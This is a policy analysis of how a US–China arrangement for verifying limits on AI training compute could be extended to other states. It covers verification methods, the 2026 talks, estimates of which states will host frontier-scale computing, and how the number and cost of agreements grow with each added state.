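# Scaling Pairwise AI Verification from the United States and China to Many States

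## Two-party verification of AI and the state of US–China talks

Verification is how one party to an agreement gets evidence of whether another is keeping it. Arms control has long depended on it. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that new ways of checking missiles widened the range of realistic deals late in the Cold War, which helped produce the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. Researchers now ask whether governments could do something similar for artificial intelligence. They most often consider a pairwise, or bilateral, arrangement in which the United States and China would agree to limits on the development of advanced AI and check each other's compliance without a third body. No such arrangement existed at the start of December 2026.

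A US–China agreement would not cover every state that matters. The Gulf states, the United Kingdom, India and other third states (any state other than the United States and China) also have data centres or plans for them, and a limit on two countries does not by itself restrict training runs elsewhere. Whether a pairwise arrangement could be extended to third states depends first on what the United States and China would check, and how.

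### Why the checks fall on computing power

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power, or "compute". Harack and colleagues regard compute as the easiest of these to control because it is physical. Anyone with access to a dataset or code can copy it in minutes and carry it over a border on a disk, whereas a chip sits in one place and an inspector can count it. Large numbers of chips are also hard to hide. A high-end AI chip draws somewhat over a kilowatt, including cooling and networking, so a site with 100,000 of them needs well over 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Few firms can make such chips, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes the supply chain as narrow and open to monitoring.

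The usual rule is a cap on the size of a training run, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer has extra duties. A US–China agreement could set a similar threshold and prohibit runs above it, or allow them only after certain tests.

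FLOP counts are a rough proxy for danger. Scher and Thiergart chose a compute threshold as their example partly because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to support a better rule. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms may improve fast. If they do, the same compute would produce a more capable model every year, and a fixed threshold would gradually become a worse measure of danger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats verifying a limit and choosing it as separate problems, since even conclusive proof that a run stayed under a given number of operations would not show that the number was the right one.

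### How one state could check another

Baker and colleagues divide verification into two tasks. The checking state has to confirm that the declared uses of compute are what the other side claims, and rule out undeclared uses in known or hidden data centres.

The United States and China can each do some verification without the other's permission. Satellites can show large buildings, substations and cooling plant, and intelligence services can track purchases. Harack and colleagues think these unilateral methods reveal a rival's activity in broad terms, such as its investment in compute and power, but give no reliable detail about what the machines are computing. Baker and colleagues list satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods. Scher and Thiergart are wary of any plan that depends on finding secret sites and would rather track chips, because developers are learning to train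 one model across many smaller data centres, which may not stand out in satellite images.

The parties need a register of AI chips. They establish where every chip is on a starting date, either from declarations that inspectors confirm or by monitoring the factories, and then track the chips. In the low-technology version, foreign inspectors count chips in data centres and install cameras, mainly so that no declared chip leaves unnoticed. Scher and Thiergart think states could begin this immediately if they granted inspectors access. This approach fails if smugglers can take chips out of the supply chain before anyone registers them.

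A checker who knows where the chips are must still find out what they are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called "compute accounting", in which the operator logs its workloads, the other side tests samples of the log, and the operator then shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. Suppose, for illustration, that a forbidden run uses 10²⁵ FLOP and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. The run would take about 7 million chip-hours, or a month on 10,000 chips. Those chips supply about 88 million chip-hours a year, so the operator must account for roughly 92 per cent of them to rule out such a run. With ten such sites that can train together, the figure rises above 99 per cent.

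The checker could test the log by re-running a sample of the declared jobs and comparing the results, but this requires a data centre that both sides trust not to leak the code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They also doubt that power consumption alone would distinguish training from other work if a state were trying to deceive, although temporary access to the code would help. They are more hopeful about throttling the connections between groups of chips. A block of 128 chips with fast links inside and very slow links outside can still serve text to users, but it cannot efficiently exchange the updates that a large distributed training run requires. Throttling requires physical access and continued monitoring, but not access to the code.

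Devices could do some of this work. Some approaches rely on features inside the chip, including attestation, a signed statement about a chip's identity, location or workload that a distant party can check. Others use equipment beside the chip, either taps that record traffic between chips or sensors that measure power. Scher and Thiergart single out a secure add-on processor that could, for instance, save snapshots of a chip's memory to compare with the declared job. They estimate that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

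The last source of evidence is people. Three of the six "layers" of verification that Baker and colleagues propose are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary national intelligence work. None of them needs new technology. How well they work depends on how many people know about a violation, how loyal those people are, and how well they lie, and nobody can quantify that with confidence in advance.

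### What states could use now

The three reports appear to disagree. Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon. Harack and colleagues rate rules on data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, during which states would have to install special-purpose hardware and build a mutually verified data centre. Baker and colleagues take an intermediate view. They expect the personnel-based layers to offer some assurance with little preparation, but they expect that a determined state could get around the on-chip and off-chip layers until much more research is done.

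Most of the gap comes from different assumptions about what a state will let a rival see. Scher and Thiergart also say that the vast majority of their methods need years of research, and their optimism rests on using inspectors where no device exists. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst, including treaties that cover military and intelligence uses of AI, where no government is likely to let a foreign inspector read the code. In 2026, two willing states could probably count and locate each other's declared chips with people and cameras. They probably could not confidently confirm compliance with a FLOP ceiling without either exposing a good deal of secret work or waiting for hardware that nobody has yet proved. Baker and colleagues, whose paper is a working draft without formal peer review, say that many of the technologies have not been built or seriously stress-tested.

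### What two parties make easier

Pairwise verification has some advantages that are easy to overlook until a third party turns up.

Reciprocity helps limit what each side demands in a two-party arrangement. Harack and colleagues distinguish a Prover, who tries to show compliance, from a Verifier, who judges the evidence. In a US–China arrangement, each state would be both. American negotiators who asked to enter Chinese data centres at short notice would know that Chinese inspectors could then do the same in Virginia or Texas. Neither side needs a general theory of how intrusive inspections should be, because each would have to accept the same inspections it demands. The bargain is also roughly even, since both states have large AI industries to inspect and to protect.

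Secrecy is also easier to manage with two parties. Harack and colleagues call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some AI agreements. The openness that proves compliance may also reveal to a rival how a model works or what a military uses it for. In a two-party agreement, each state exposes one set of secrets to one rival. Its security services can plan around what that rival already knows, and they know where to look first if something leaks. Equipment and trusted data centres have to satisfy only two sets of engineers, though even that is difficult.

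A two-party agreement needs no court or vote to impose a sanction, because a state that believes the other is cheating can withdraw and resume its own training. Baker and colleagues want verification because neither state will accept restraint if the other may be racing ahead, and the threat of withdrawal carries weight for the same reason. They add that refusing to cooperate with a check could itself count as a violation, as it can in nuclear non-proliferation. Under a pairwise arrangement, the aggrieved state would decide for itself whether a refusal was a violation. The weakness of this sanction is that withdrawal is all or nothing, and a government with ambiguous evidence may prefer a doubtful agreement to none.

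All of this assumes that only the two parties have compute worth worrying about. Scher and Thiergart note that concentrating compute, for example through export controls, makes monitoring easier because fewer governments have to take part.

### Where the talks stand

According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, US and Chinese officials held their first intergovernmental dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue under the next US administration.

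President Trump and Xi discussed AI again at their summit in May 2026, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). The new dialogue came out of the trade negotiations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent lead it, according to a statement from China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The ministry confirmed that the two had already held a first session and that the next was due before the end of November. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026), published while Xi was visiting Washington, also reported the first session.

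After the visit, both governments described the same two agreements. The White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version in nearly the same terms, but the White House said the leaders had agreed to speak of "super intelligence", while the Chinese statement used only "artificial intelligence".

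Neither agreement involves verification. The dialogue and hotline carry only what each side chooses to tell the other. They could matter a good deal if an American company's AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure and Washington had to persuade Beijing that nobody had ordered an attack, but they would give neither government independent evidence about the other's training runs. Little detail about the hotline is public. An investor AFP consulted for The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* wanted to know whether the text defines an "incident" and who staffs each end of the line.

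Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, on the margins of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The two accounts of this meeting overlap less. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records an agreement to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. On AI, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports Xi saying the two countries should coordinate more closely against safety risks and keep AI under human control.

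Trump went further the next day, telling reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report, found no announced details of what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would settle them or how they would apply. The same day, Bessent also described an agreement that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement from the talks includes this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Xi's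 published remark about human control is compatible with Bessent's account but does not confirm it.

Both governments have reported the dialogue and the incident channel, but so far only American officials have reported the guardrails and the military understanding. Neither government has published verification terms or a limit on AI development that would need them. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent expected a more modest step, an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models before release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, over the objections of China's foreign and commerce ministries.

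The next occasion for talks is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The German investor site aktiencheck.de, in *Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami* (2026), relays a South China Morning Post report that lists AI regulation among the topics for Trump and Xi there. The two governments have so far given different signals about involving other countries. Trump spoke of "the two of us" and has declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, welcomed the bilateral dialogue but wanted the United Nations at the centre of any global system. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in Miami, and enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, relaying Politico, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to bring wealthy countries into an AI "pact" at the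 Manchester summit in November 2027, and that he would need both Washington and Beijing to agree to it.

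## The number of states likely to host frontier-scale computing

Frontier-scale compute means enough AI chips, linked and powered, to train a model comparable to the most capable models of its time. Estimates of how many states other than the United States and China have it vary, partly because some analysts count the places where the machines are and others count the firms that own or use them. The number also depends on how large a training run has to be before it matters.

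### Four roles in one data centre

A country can host a data centre, own its chips, make those chips, or develop the models that run on them. These roles often fall to different countries. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, link Swiss companies to nine positions in the AI supply chain but find only one on Swiss territory. For Vietnam, they find one position held by its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link is enough to show that a government has control.

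Stargate UAE, a campus planned for the United Arab Emirates, involves at least three countries. According to *U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez 2025), its owner and funder is G42, an AI firm that the Emirati government effectively controls. The American companies OpenAI and Oracle would run the models and cloud services, and Nvidia, also American, would supply the chips. SoftBank of Japan is another partner. Taiwan is arguably a fourth country involved, because TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip there, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

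The UAE's total depends heavily on whether chips are counted by territory or by owner. Chavez describes a preliminary agreement under which the United States might allow up to 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year into the UAE, with about 100,000 going to G42 and the rest to American firms building there. A count by territory would include all of these chips in the UAE's total, while a count by owner would include only G42's share, about a fifth.

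American firms play a similar part in many other countries. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, collected data on 775 data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operate 18 per cent of the projects. Measured by investment value, their share is 48 per cent, or 56 per cent among projects with a reported AI use. These figures are rough because the researchers could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf deals. Their legal point, which doesn't depend on the exact shares, is that a single site can fall under two legal systems, because the host government has authority over its territory and the operator's home government can claim authority over its companies abroad.

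Counting by developer gives the shortest list of states. Poleg's data dashboard, which uses a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks AI development, attributes nearly all the compute used to train frontier models to the United States and China. Ownership of compute is almost as concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. However, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* cautions that most frontier developers train on chips that belong to someone else.

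For verification, a count of states should start with those that host the computing. For example, an American operator in the UAE could hand over its records, but it could not admit a Chinese inspector if the Emirati government objected.

### Where AI compute stands today

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records and data on domestic production to estimate where AI chips have ended up since 2022. Banyan Hill's investor newsletter, *Chart of the Week*, repeats Epoch's figures for shorter periods. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) introduced an older series that adds up the performance of known clusters. Richardson and colleagues also cite an estimate from Synergy Research Group, a market research firm, which probably covers cloud computing in general, not only AI.

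| What the estimate covers | Date | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI compute delivered since 2022 (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% | about 18% |
| New AI compute (Banyan Hill) | First half of 2026 | 78% | not separate | 22%, with China |
| Performance of known AI clusters (Epoch AI) | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | about 10% |
| Compute capacity (Synergy, in Richardson and colleagues) | 2025 | 54% | not given | 46%, with China |

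By AI-specific measures, all states other than the United States and China together have between a tenth and a fifth of the world's compute. The American share of new compute has also risen. It was 60 to 63 per cent each year from 2022 to 2024, 72 per cent in 2025 and 78 per cent in early 2026. Germany, Japan and France, which used to be leaders in scientific supercomputing, had only marginal shares of AI clusters by May 2025.

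The cluster series is often cited, but it is incomplete. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses it to give totals for October 2025 in "H100-equivalents", which count each chip as the number of Nvidia H100s with the same peak speed. The totals are 1,079,000 for the United States, 231,000 for China and 79,000 for the other G7 countries together. Stanford HAI puts the world total at 17.1 million, so the known clusters made up less than a tenth of it. The shares may still be about right, but a few large sites missing from the data could greatly change a small country's rank.

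As a second check, Epoch AI has used satellite images and building permits to measure 99 large AI data centres, which together have 15.7 gigawatts of power for computing equipment. The five largest are all in the United States, led by SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1,246 megawatts and computing capacity equivalent to 1,475,000 H100 chips. The sites abroad include two in the Malaysian state of Johor. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity in November 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 78 per cent, and most of its sites are American. A country's absence from the database is therefore weak evidence that it has no large site.

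The largest gap in Epoch's cluster data is in China, where the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the entries as a lower bound. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two independent estimates, one based on chip supply and one on what Chinese developers would need, both near 2.8 million H100-equivalents. That is about twelve times the 231,000 in the cluster data, although the supply-side estimate also includes foreign chips that Chinese firms use remotely. ChinaTalk is confident in its figure only to within a factor of ten.

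Smuggling makes the count uncertain in third states as well. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exports of only $0.6 billion. Anyone relying on Malaysian records alone would wrongly count many of these servers as still in Malaysia.

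### Announced sites in third states

Some rankings already place the UAE second in the world. Voronoi (2025) credits it with more than 23 million H100-equivalents from about 188,000 chips. The H100-equivalent figure exceeds Stanford HAI's total for the whole world, and each chip would have to match more than 120 H100s. Both figures are close to those in a vendor study, TRG Datacenters' *The World’s Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, which used Epoch's cluster data and seems to have added planned sites to working ones.

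Announced power can also overstate how much computing a state will host. The first phase of Stargate UAE, due to open in 2026, was to have 1 GW of a 5 GW campus. About 100,000 chips are expected for that phase, and even at 2 kW each they would draw only 200 MW, a fifth of its power. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain plans a 500 MW cluster. Its first delivery of 18,000 chips would use about 7 per cent of that power on the same assumption. Chavez reported that, as of October 2025, the United States had not yet authorised the chips for Stargate UAE and nobody had disclosed a licence for Humain's first delivery.

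| State or group | Announced | Operating, or with chips specified |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates (Chavez) | 5 GW campus, first phase 1 GW | About 100,000 chips expected for the first phase |
| Saudi Arabia (Chavez) | 6.6 GW across Humain's sites, first cluster 500 MW | 18,000 chips in the first delivery |
| European Union (Abecassis and colleagues) | Five "gigafactories" by 2027 | At least 100,000 chips planned for each |
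| Germany (Abecassis and colleagues) | – | Jupiter supercomputer, 24,000 chips, operating |
| France (Abecassis and colleagues) | Alice Recoque supercomputer, 2026 | – |

Malaysia is harder to place because its capacity is spread over many campuses. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded during the debate over a US export rule since rescinded, said the country had been adding around 3 GW over a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies. That figure covers data centres of every kind. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* mentions plans for sites of several hundred megawatts in Malaysia, Japan and Australia. In countries such as India, South Korea, Taiwan and South Africa, Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of existing or planned projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator. Investment totals don't show how much money will go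 to any one site, or whether the site will hold AI chips. National plans in India, the United Kingdom, France, Norway, Japan and South Korea need a site-by-site check before they are counted as operating power.

### Fixed and moving thresholds

The number of these sites that count as frontier-scale depends on the size of training run an agreement covers. The largest run that Epoch AI knows of, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Suppose an H100 sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and the run may take 100 days. Each chip then supplies about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the run needs roughly 145,000 chips. Colossus 2 has nearly 1,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and at that density the run needs a site of about 120 MW.

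A lower limit covers many more states. At the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the same calculation gives 2,900 chips and less than 3 MW. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer could perform 10²⁵ FLOP in 12 days if its chips perform like H100s. Under that limit, inspectors would have to watch Jupiter as well as the much larger Colossus 2.

Better chips reduce the power needed for a given training run every year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months and its power every ten, which implies that compute per megawatt doubles about every 23 months. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 60 MW in late 2028 and 30 MW in late 2030. Epoch AI estimates that an Amazon site in Indiana that Anthropic uses costs $35 billion for about 1.1 GW. At the same cost per megawatt, a 30 MW site would cost roughly $1 billion,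 which dozens of governments could afford.

Better algorithms don't change how many states can cross a given FLOP limit. But governments that wanted to offset algorithmic progress would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would increase the number of states able to cross it.

The alternative is to set the limit relative to the largest site's capacity. A threshold of one tenth of that capacity would now be about 147,000 H100-equivalents, or 125 MW, almost the same as the fixed threshold. The relative threshold would rise as the largest site grew. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading machine in 2030 will need 9 GW, which would put the threshold at about 900 MW. A single-site test can also miss capable states. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, which would put it below the threshold,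 although China has frontier developers. Those developers can combine sites or rent chips abroad, and developers in third states could do the same.

A threshold that rises with the frontier keeps the number of states low because it excludes those that are only catching up. This makes sense for stopping anyone from overtaking the United States and China, but much less sense for stopping a particular danger, because a model that could help someone build a weapon in 2026 will be no safer in 2030 just because larger models exist.

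If a US–China limit stopped both countries from increasing their largest training runs, a threshold defined by the largest run would stop rising too, and third states would gradually reach it. Negotiators could instead tie the threshold to the largest data centre, which would keep it rising as companies built more capacity to serve users, but the permitted size of foreign runs would then grow with American demand for chatbots. On balance, a fixed threshold fits a safety agreement better, and states that adopt one should expect the number of hosts to grow.

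### A range for 2028 and 2030

Published forecasts mostly project the size of the largest site or the split of compute between regions, rather than the number of host states. Europe 2031, for example, projects that in 2031 China will have about 15 per cent of global compute, Europe 5 per cent, and the rest of the world outside the United States 11 per cent. The combined 16 per cent for Europe and the rest is close to the share that third states have received since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that new computing capacity grows by a factor of about 2.5 each year, so with a constant share, third states would receive about six times as much new capacity per year after two years.

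Announcements provide a rough count of the states likely to host sites that meet the moving threshold of one tenth of the largest site's power. If the largest site grows at a steady rate from Colossus 2 to the projected 9 GW machine, it would reach a little over 3 GW in late 2028. If it doubles every ten months, it would reach about 7 GW by then. The threshold would therefore be between 300 and 700 MW of IT power. The lower figure is more plausible because Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* projects that no site will be much larger than Colossus 2 before the second half of 2027.

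In 2028 the UAE would probably qualify if its first phase is finished and filled with chips. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to a site's IT power, so a 1 GW site has roughly 670 to 830 MW for computers. Saudi Arabia's 500 MW cluster would qualify only if the threshold were near the bottom of its range. Malaysia, Japan and Australia would each need to complete one of their larger planned sites. India, South Korea, Taiwan and South Africa might qualify if each put $10 billion into a single site, which would buy about 300 MW at the Indiana site's cost per megawatt. The estimate for 2028 therefore ranges from one state besides the United States and China to about ten, including one European country.

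By 2030 the threshold would be 900 MW. If the Emirati campus stopped at its first phase, there might be no state above the threshold besides the United States and China. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 GW of very large projects outside the United States, Europe and China. If the Emirati and Saudi plans make up about half of that, the remaining 12 GW could support a 2 GW site in each of six countries. Adding the two Gulf states and a couple of European hosts would give an upper figure of about ten. This is the same as in 2028 because the threshold rises as fast as the plans. Under the fixed threshold of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, all of these countries would qualify by 2030, along with many others that nobody now considers AI powers.

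The lower half of both ranges looks more likely because the chips specified so far would use only a small part of the announced power.

### Concentration or spread

Rising costs favour the concentration of frontier-scale computing in a few states. Abecassis and colleagues project that between 2026 and 2028 the cost of the leading training run will rise from $1.1 billion to $6.6 billion, and the cost of the leading cluster's hardware from $5.7 billion to $20.6 billion. The Indiana site's $35 billion cost suggests that the hardware projection is too low, although that figure includes more than hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that the leading machine of 2030 will cost $200 billion, which few governments could pay. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026), the largest American technology companies were set to spend about $670 billion on compute clusters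 in 2026.

Chip supply also favours the United States. One Taiwanese manufacturer makes almost every leading chip, and many exports require an American licence. China cannot yet offer other countries much of an alternative, because Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The need for electricity could spread frontier-scale computing to more states. The Carnegie Endowment finds that investors care more about how quickly a site can get power than about energy prices or tax breaks. It calls the American lead fragile because grid capacity, permits and local opposition increasingly delay new sites. Gulf states can offer energy and capital, and a government that wants its own AI industry may accept a poor return on its investment. However, in April 2026 Epoch AI warned that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion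 and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. American developers may also move some training abroad to find power, which would raise the number of host states without adding developers.

Mid-sized economies could also pool their resources. The *Blueprint*, co-written by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, argues that no such country can sustain a frontier programme alone but that a group of them could. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, so each new member lowers the others' share. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The partnership the *Blueprint* proposes does not yet exist, and the paper concedes that keeping up would probably take significantly more investment. The plan seems more likely to produce a good model than to match the largest American sites. The five European gigafactories together would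 have at least 500,000 chips. That is enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's but, if each chip matched an H100, only about a third of the capacity of Colossus 2.

A pooled project could add one host state or several. If the members trained at a single site, inspectors would deal with one host, though every member would have secrets there. If they linked the gigafactories, as many as five countries could host parts of the same run, and each site might stay below a threshold that the whole run exceeded.

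## How the number of arrangements grows with each state

In a US–China agreement, each country inspects the other, so there are two inspecting relations. If a third state joins and every pair makes its own agreement, there are three agreements and six inspecting relations. With n states, each can inspect n − 1 others, which gives n(n − 1) inspecting relations. Each agreement covers two of these, so there are n(n − 1)/2 agreements.

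Other patterns need fewer agreements. In a hub-and-spoke arrangement, one central state signs an agreement with each of the other n − 1 states, and those states sign none with each other. If the United States and China are both hubs, each of the n − 2 third states signs with both of them and the hubs sign with each other, making 2(n − 2) + 1 agreements. States could also set up an inspectorate, a standing international body whose staff conduct inspections for all members. Each state then needs an agreement only with that body, making n agreements.

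| States (n) | Every pair: agreements | Every pair: inspecting relations | One hub: agreements | Two hubs: agreements | One inspectorate: agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 | 9 | 17 | 10 |
| 20 | 190 | 380 | 19 | 37 | 20 |

An eleventh state joining a full pairwise network of ten would need ten new agreements. It would need two if the network had two hubs, and one if it had a single hub or an inspectorate. Between one and ten states besides the United States and China might host frontier-scale computing by 2028. If every pair had an agreement, that would mean 3 to 66 agreements in total, or 21 with five additional states.

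If governments lowered the compute limit over time, more states would have to be included. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect this to make enforcement more expensive.

### Costs that grow with pairs, sites and states

The work of negotiation and liaison grows with the number of pairs. Each pair has to agree on what inspectors may see and how much notice they must give, and each side needs officials to arrange visits and handle disputes with that partner. The work recurs whenever the rules change. To lower a FLOP limit, ten states in a full pairwise network have to amend 45 agreements, and until they finish, different limits apply to different pairs.

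The risk that a host's secrets will leak grows with the number of states inspecting it. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "whole-lab inspections", in which human auditors would monitor a company closely enough to know what research it was doing. Admitting one foreign team on those terms is already a large concession, and in a ten-state network each host would admit nine. Suppose each inspecting state has a 5 per cent chance a year of leaking something important, independently of the others. The annual chance of at least one leak is then 37 per cent for a host that admits nine states and 62 per cent for one that admits nineteen. A host with more inspecting states would also have more suspects to investigate after a leak.

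Fear of losing trade secrets has damaged verification before. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), it led the US pharmaceutical industry to lobby in the 1990s against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention.

More sites require more equipment and inspectors' time, but the arrangement determines how many times these must be paid for at each site. If ten states have 20 sites between them and every state checks each foreign site itself, there are 180 combinations of site and inspecting state, compared with 20 sites for a single inspectorate to check. States could share cameras to save money, but each would then depend on equipment that another state had installed.

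Under any arrangement, each government needs its own law that lets inspectors in, an office to receive them and an initial declaration of its chips. The cost of tracking new chips at the factory depends much less on the number of states. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need and that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the most advanced lithography machines. A single tracking system at these firms could serve three states or twenty if they all accepted its records.

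### An illustrative break-even

Suppose each pairwise agreement costs an amount c a year to run, while an inspectorate costs 20c plus 2c for each member. For nine states, a full pairwise network costs 36c, slightly less than the inspectorate's 38c. For ten, the network costs 45c and the inspectorate 40c, so pairwise verification becomes more expensive at the tenth state. These figures are invented, and the budgets of real inspectorates could give quite different ratios, so it is important to know how much this crossover point shifts under other assumptions.

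| Assumption changed | Pairwise becomes dearer at |
|---|---|
| None | 10 states |
| Inspectorate's fixed cost is 10c | 8 states |
| Inspectorate's fixed cost is 40c | 12 states |
| Inspectorate's fixed cost is 100c | 17 states |
| Inspectorate costs 4c per member | 13 states |
| Each state has two sites, and each site costs an extra c/4 per inspecting party | 7 states |
| Only half the pairs need an agreement | 15 states |
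| Only a quarter of the pairs need an agreement | 24 states |
| Two hubs instead of every pair | Never |

Doubling the inspectorate's fixed cost moves the break-even with the pairwise network from ten states to only twelve, because the network's cost grows roughly with the square of the number of states. Halving the share of pairs that need an agreement instead moves it to fifteen. The inspectorate always costs 23c more than the two-hub arrangement, because each new state adds 2c to both totals. If each member added only c to the inspectorate's cost, the two-hub arrangement would become more expensive at 24 states.

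Each state also has to find its own share of the total cost worth paying. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause in AI development between two powers. In the model, cooperation can last only if the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. In Gan's main example, each state gains 1.5 units and pays about 0.86 for monitoring at the start of the pause. If a state had to pay the same again to monitor a second partner, its cost would be about 1.72, more than the gain. A second partner might also raise the gain, but the model can't be used to determine by how much, because it has only two states and its payoffs are assumptions.

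The model also shows why it is unrealistic to assume that every pair needs the same amount of monitoring. A trailing state with as much compute as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. A pair of near-equals would therefore need more monitoring than a pair in which one state is far behind. Gan counts the resources spent on monitoring but not the security risk of revealing secrets to a rival, which is the drawback most likely to make a full pairwise network unattractive.

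### How many pairs need an agreement

Governments already run very large networks of bilateral treaties. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, count more than 2,700 bilateral investment treaties, and 176 countries have signed at least one. Those countries form 15,400 possible pairs, so roughly 18 per cent of the pairs have a treaty. About 2,000 more bilateral treaties deal with double taxation, according to *The Political Economy of Bilateralism and Multilateralism*. A few dozen AI agreements would not be an unusual number for foreign ministries to handle.

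Investment treaties cost little to run, however, because most follow a standard model and a foreign company notices at once if the host government breaks the rules at its expense. A secret training run may have no victim to complain, so an AI agreement has to pay inspectors to find violations.

Many pairs of states might not need an AI agreement, because allies may trust each other. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including the United Kingdom, India, Japan and the UAE, signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. Those ten states and China form 55 pairs. If the ten signatories trusted one another, only their ten pairings with China would need agreements.

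That is probably too optimistic. The signatories promised to cooperate against the theft and smuggling of AI technology, but they might not trust one another to limit their own training runs. Nuclear history also gives reasons to check on allies. Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, describes how South Korea, which had a security arrangement with the United States, announced that it would buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for a bomb. The United States stopped the purchase by threatening to withhold fuel and equipment for a reactor and promising to keep its troops in South Korea. Something similar happened with Taiwan in 1975 and 1976.

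Small hosts may also decide not to inspect anyone. Inspection takes trained staff and intelligence to direct them, and a country with one large data centre may have little use for the right to inspect American or Chinese ones. If only the United States and China inspect, ten states need 18 inspecting relations instead of 90, and 17 agreements instead of 45, the same as with two hubs. If a third state also inspects everyone, the totals rise to 27 relations and 24 agreements, and they move closer to the full 90 and 45 with each further state that insists on reciprocity.

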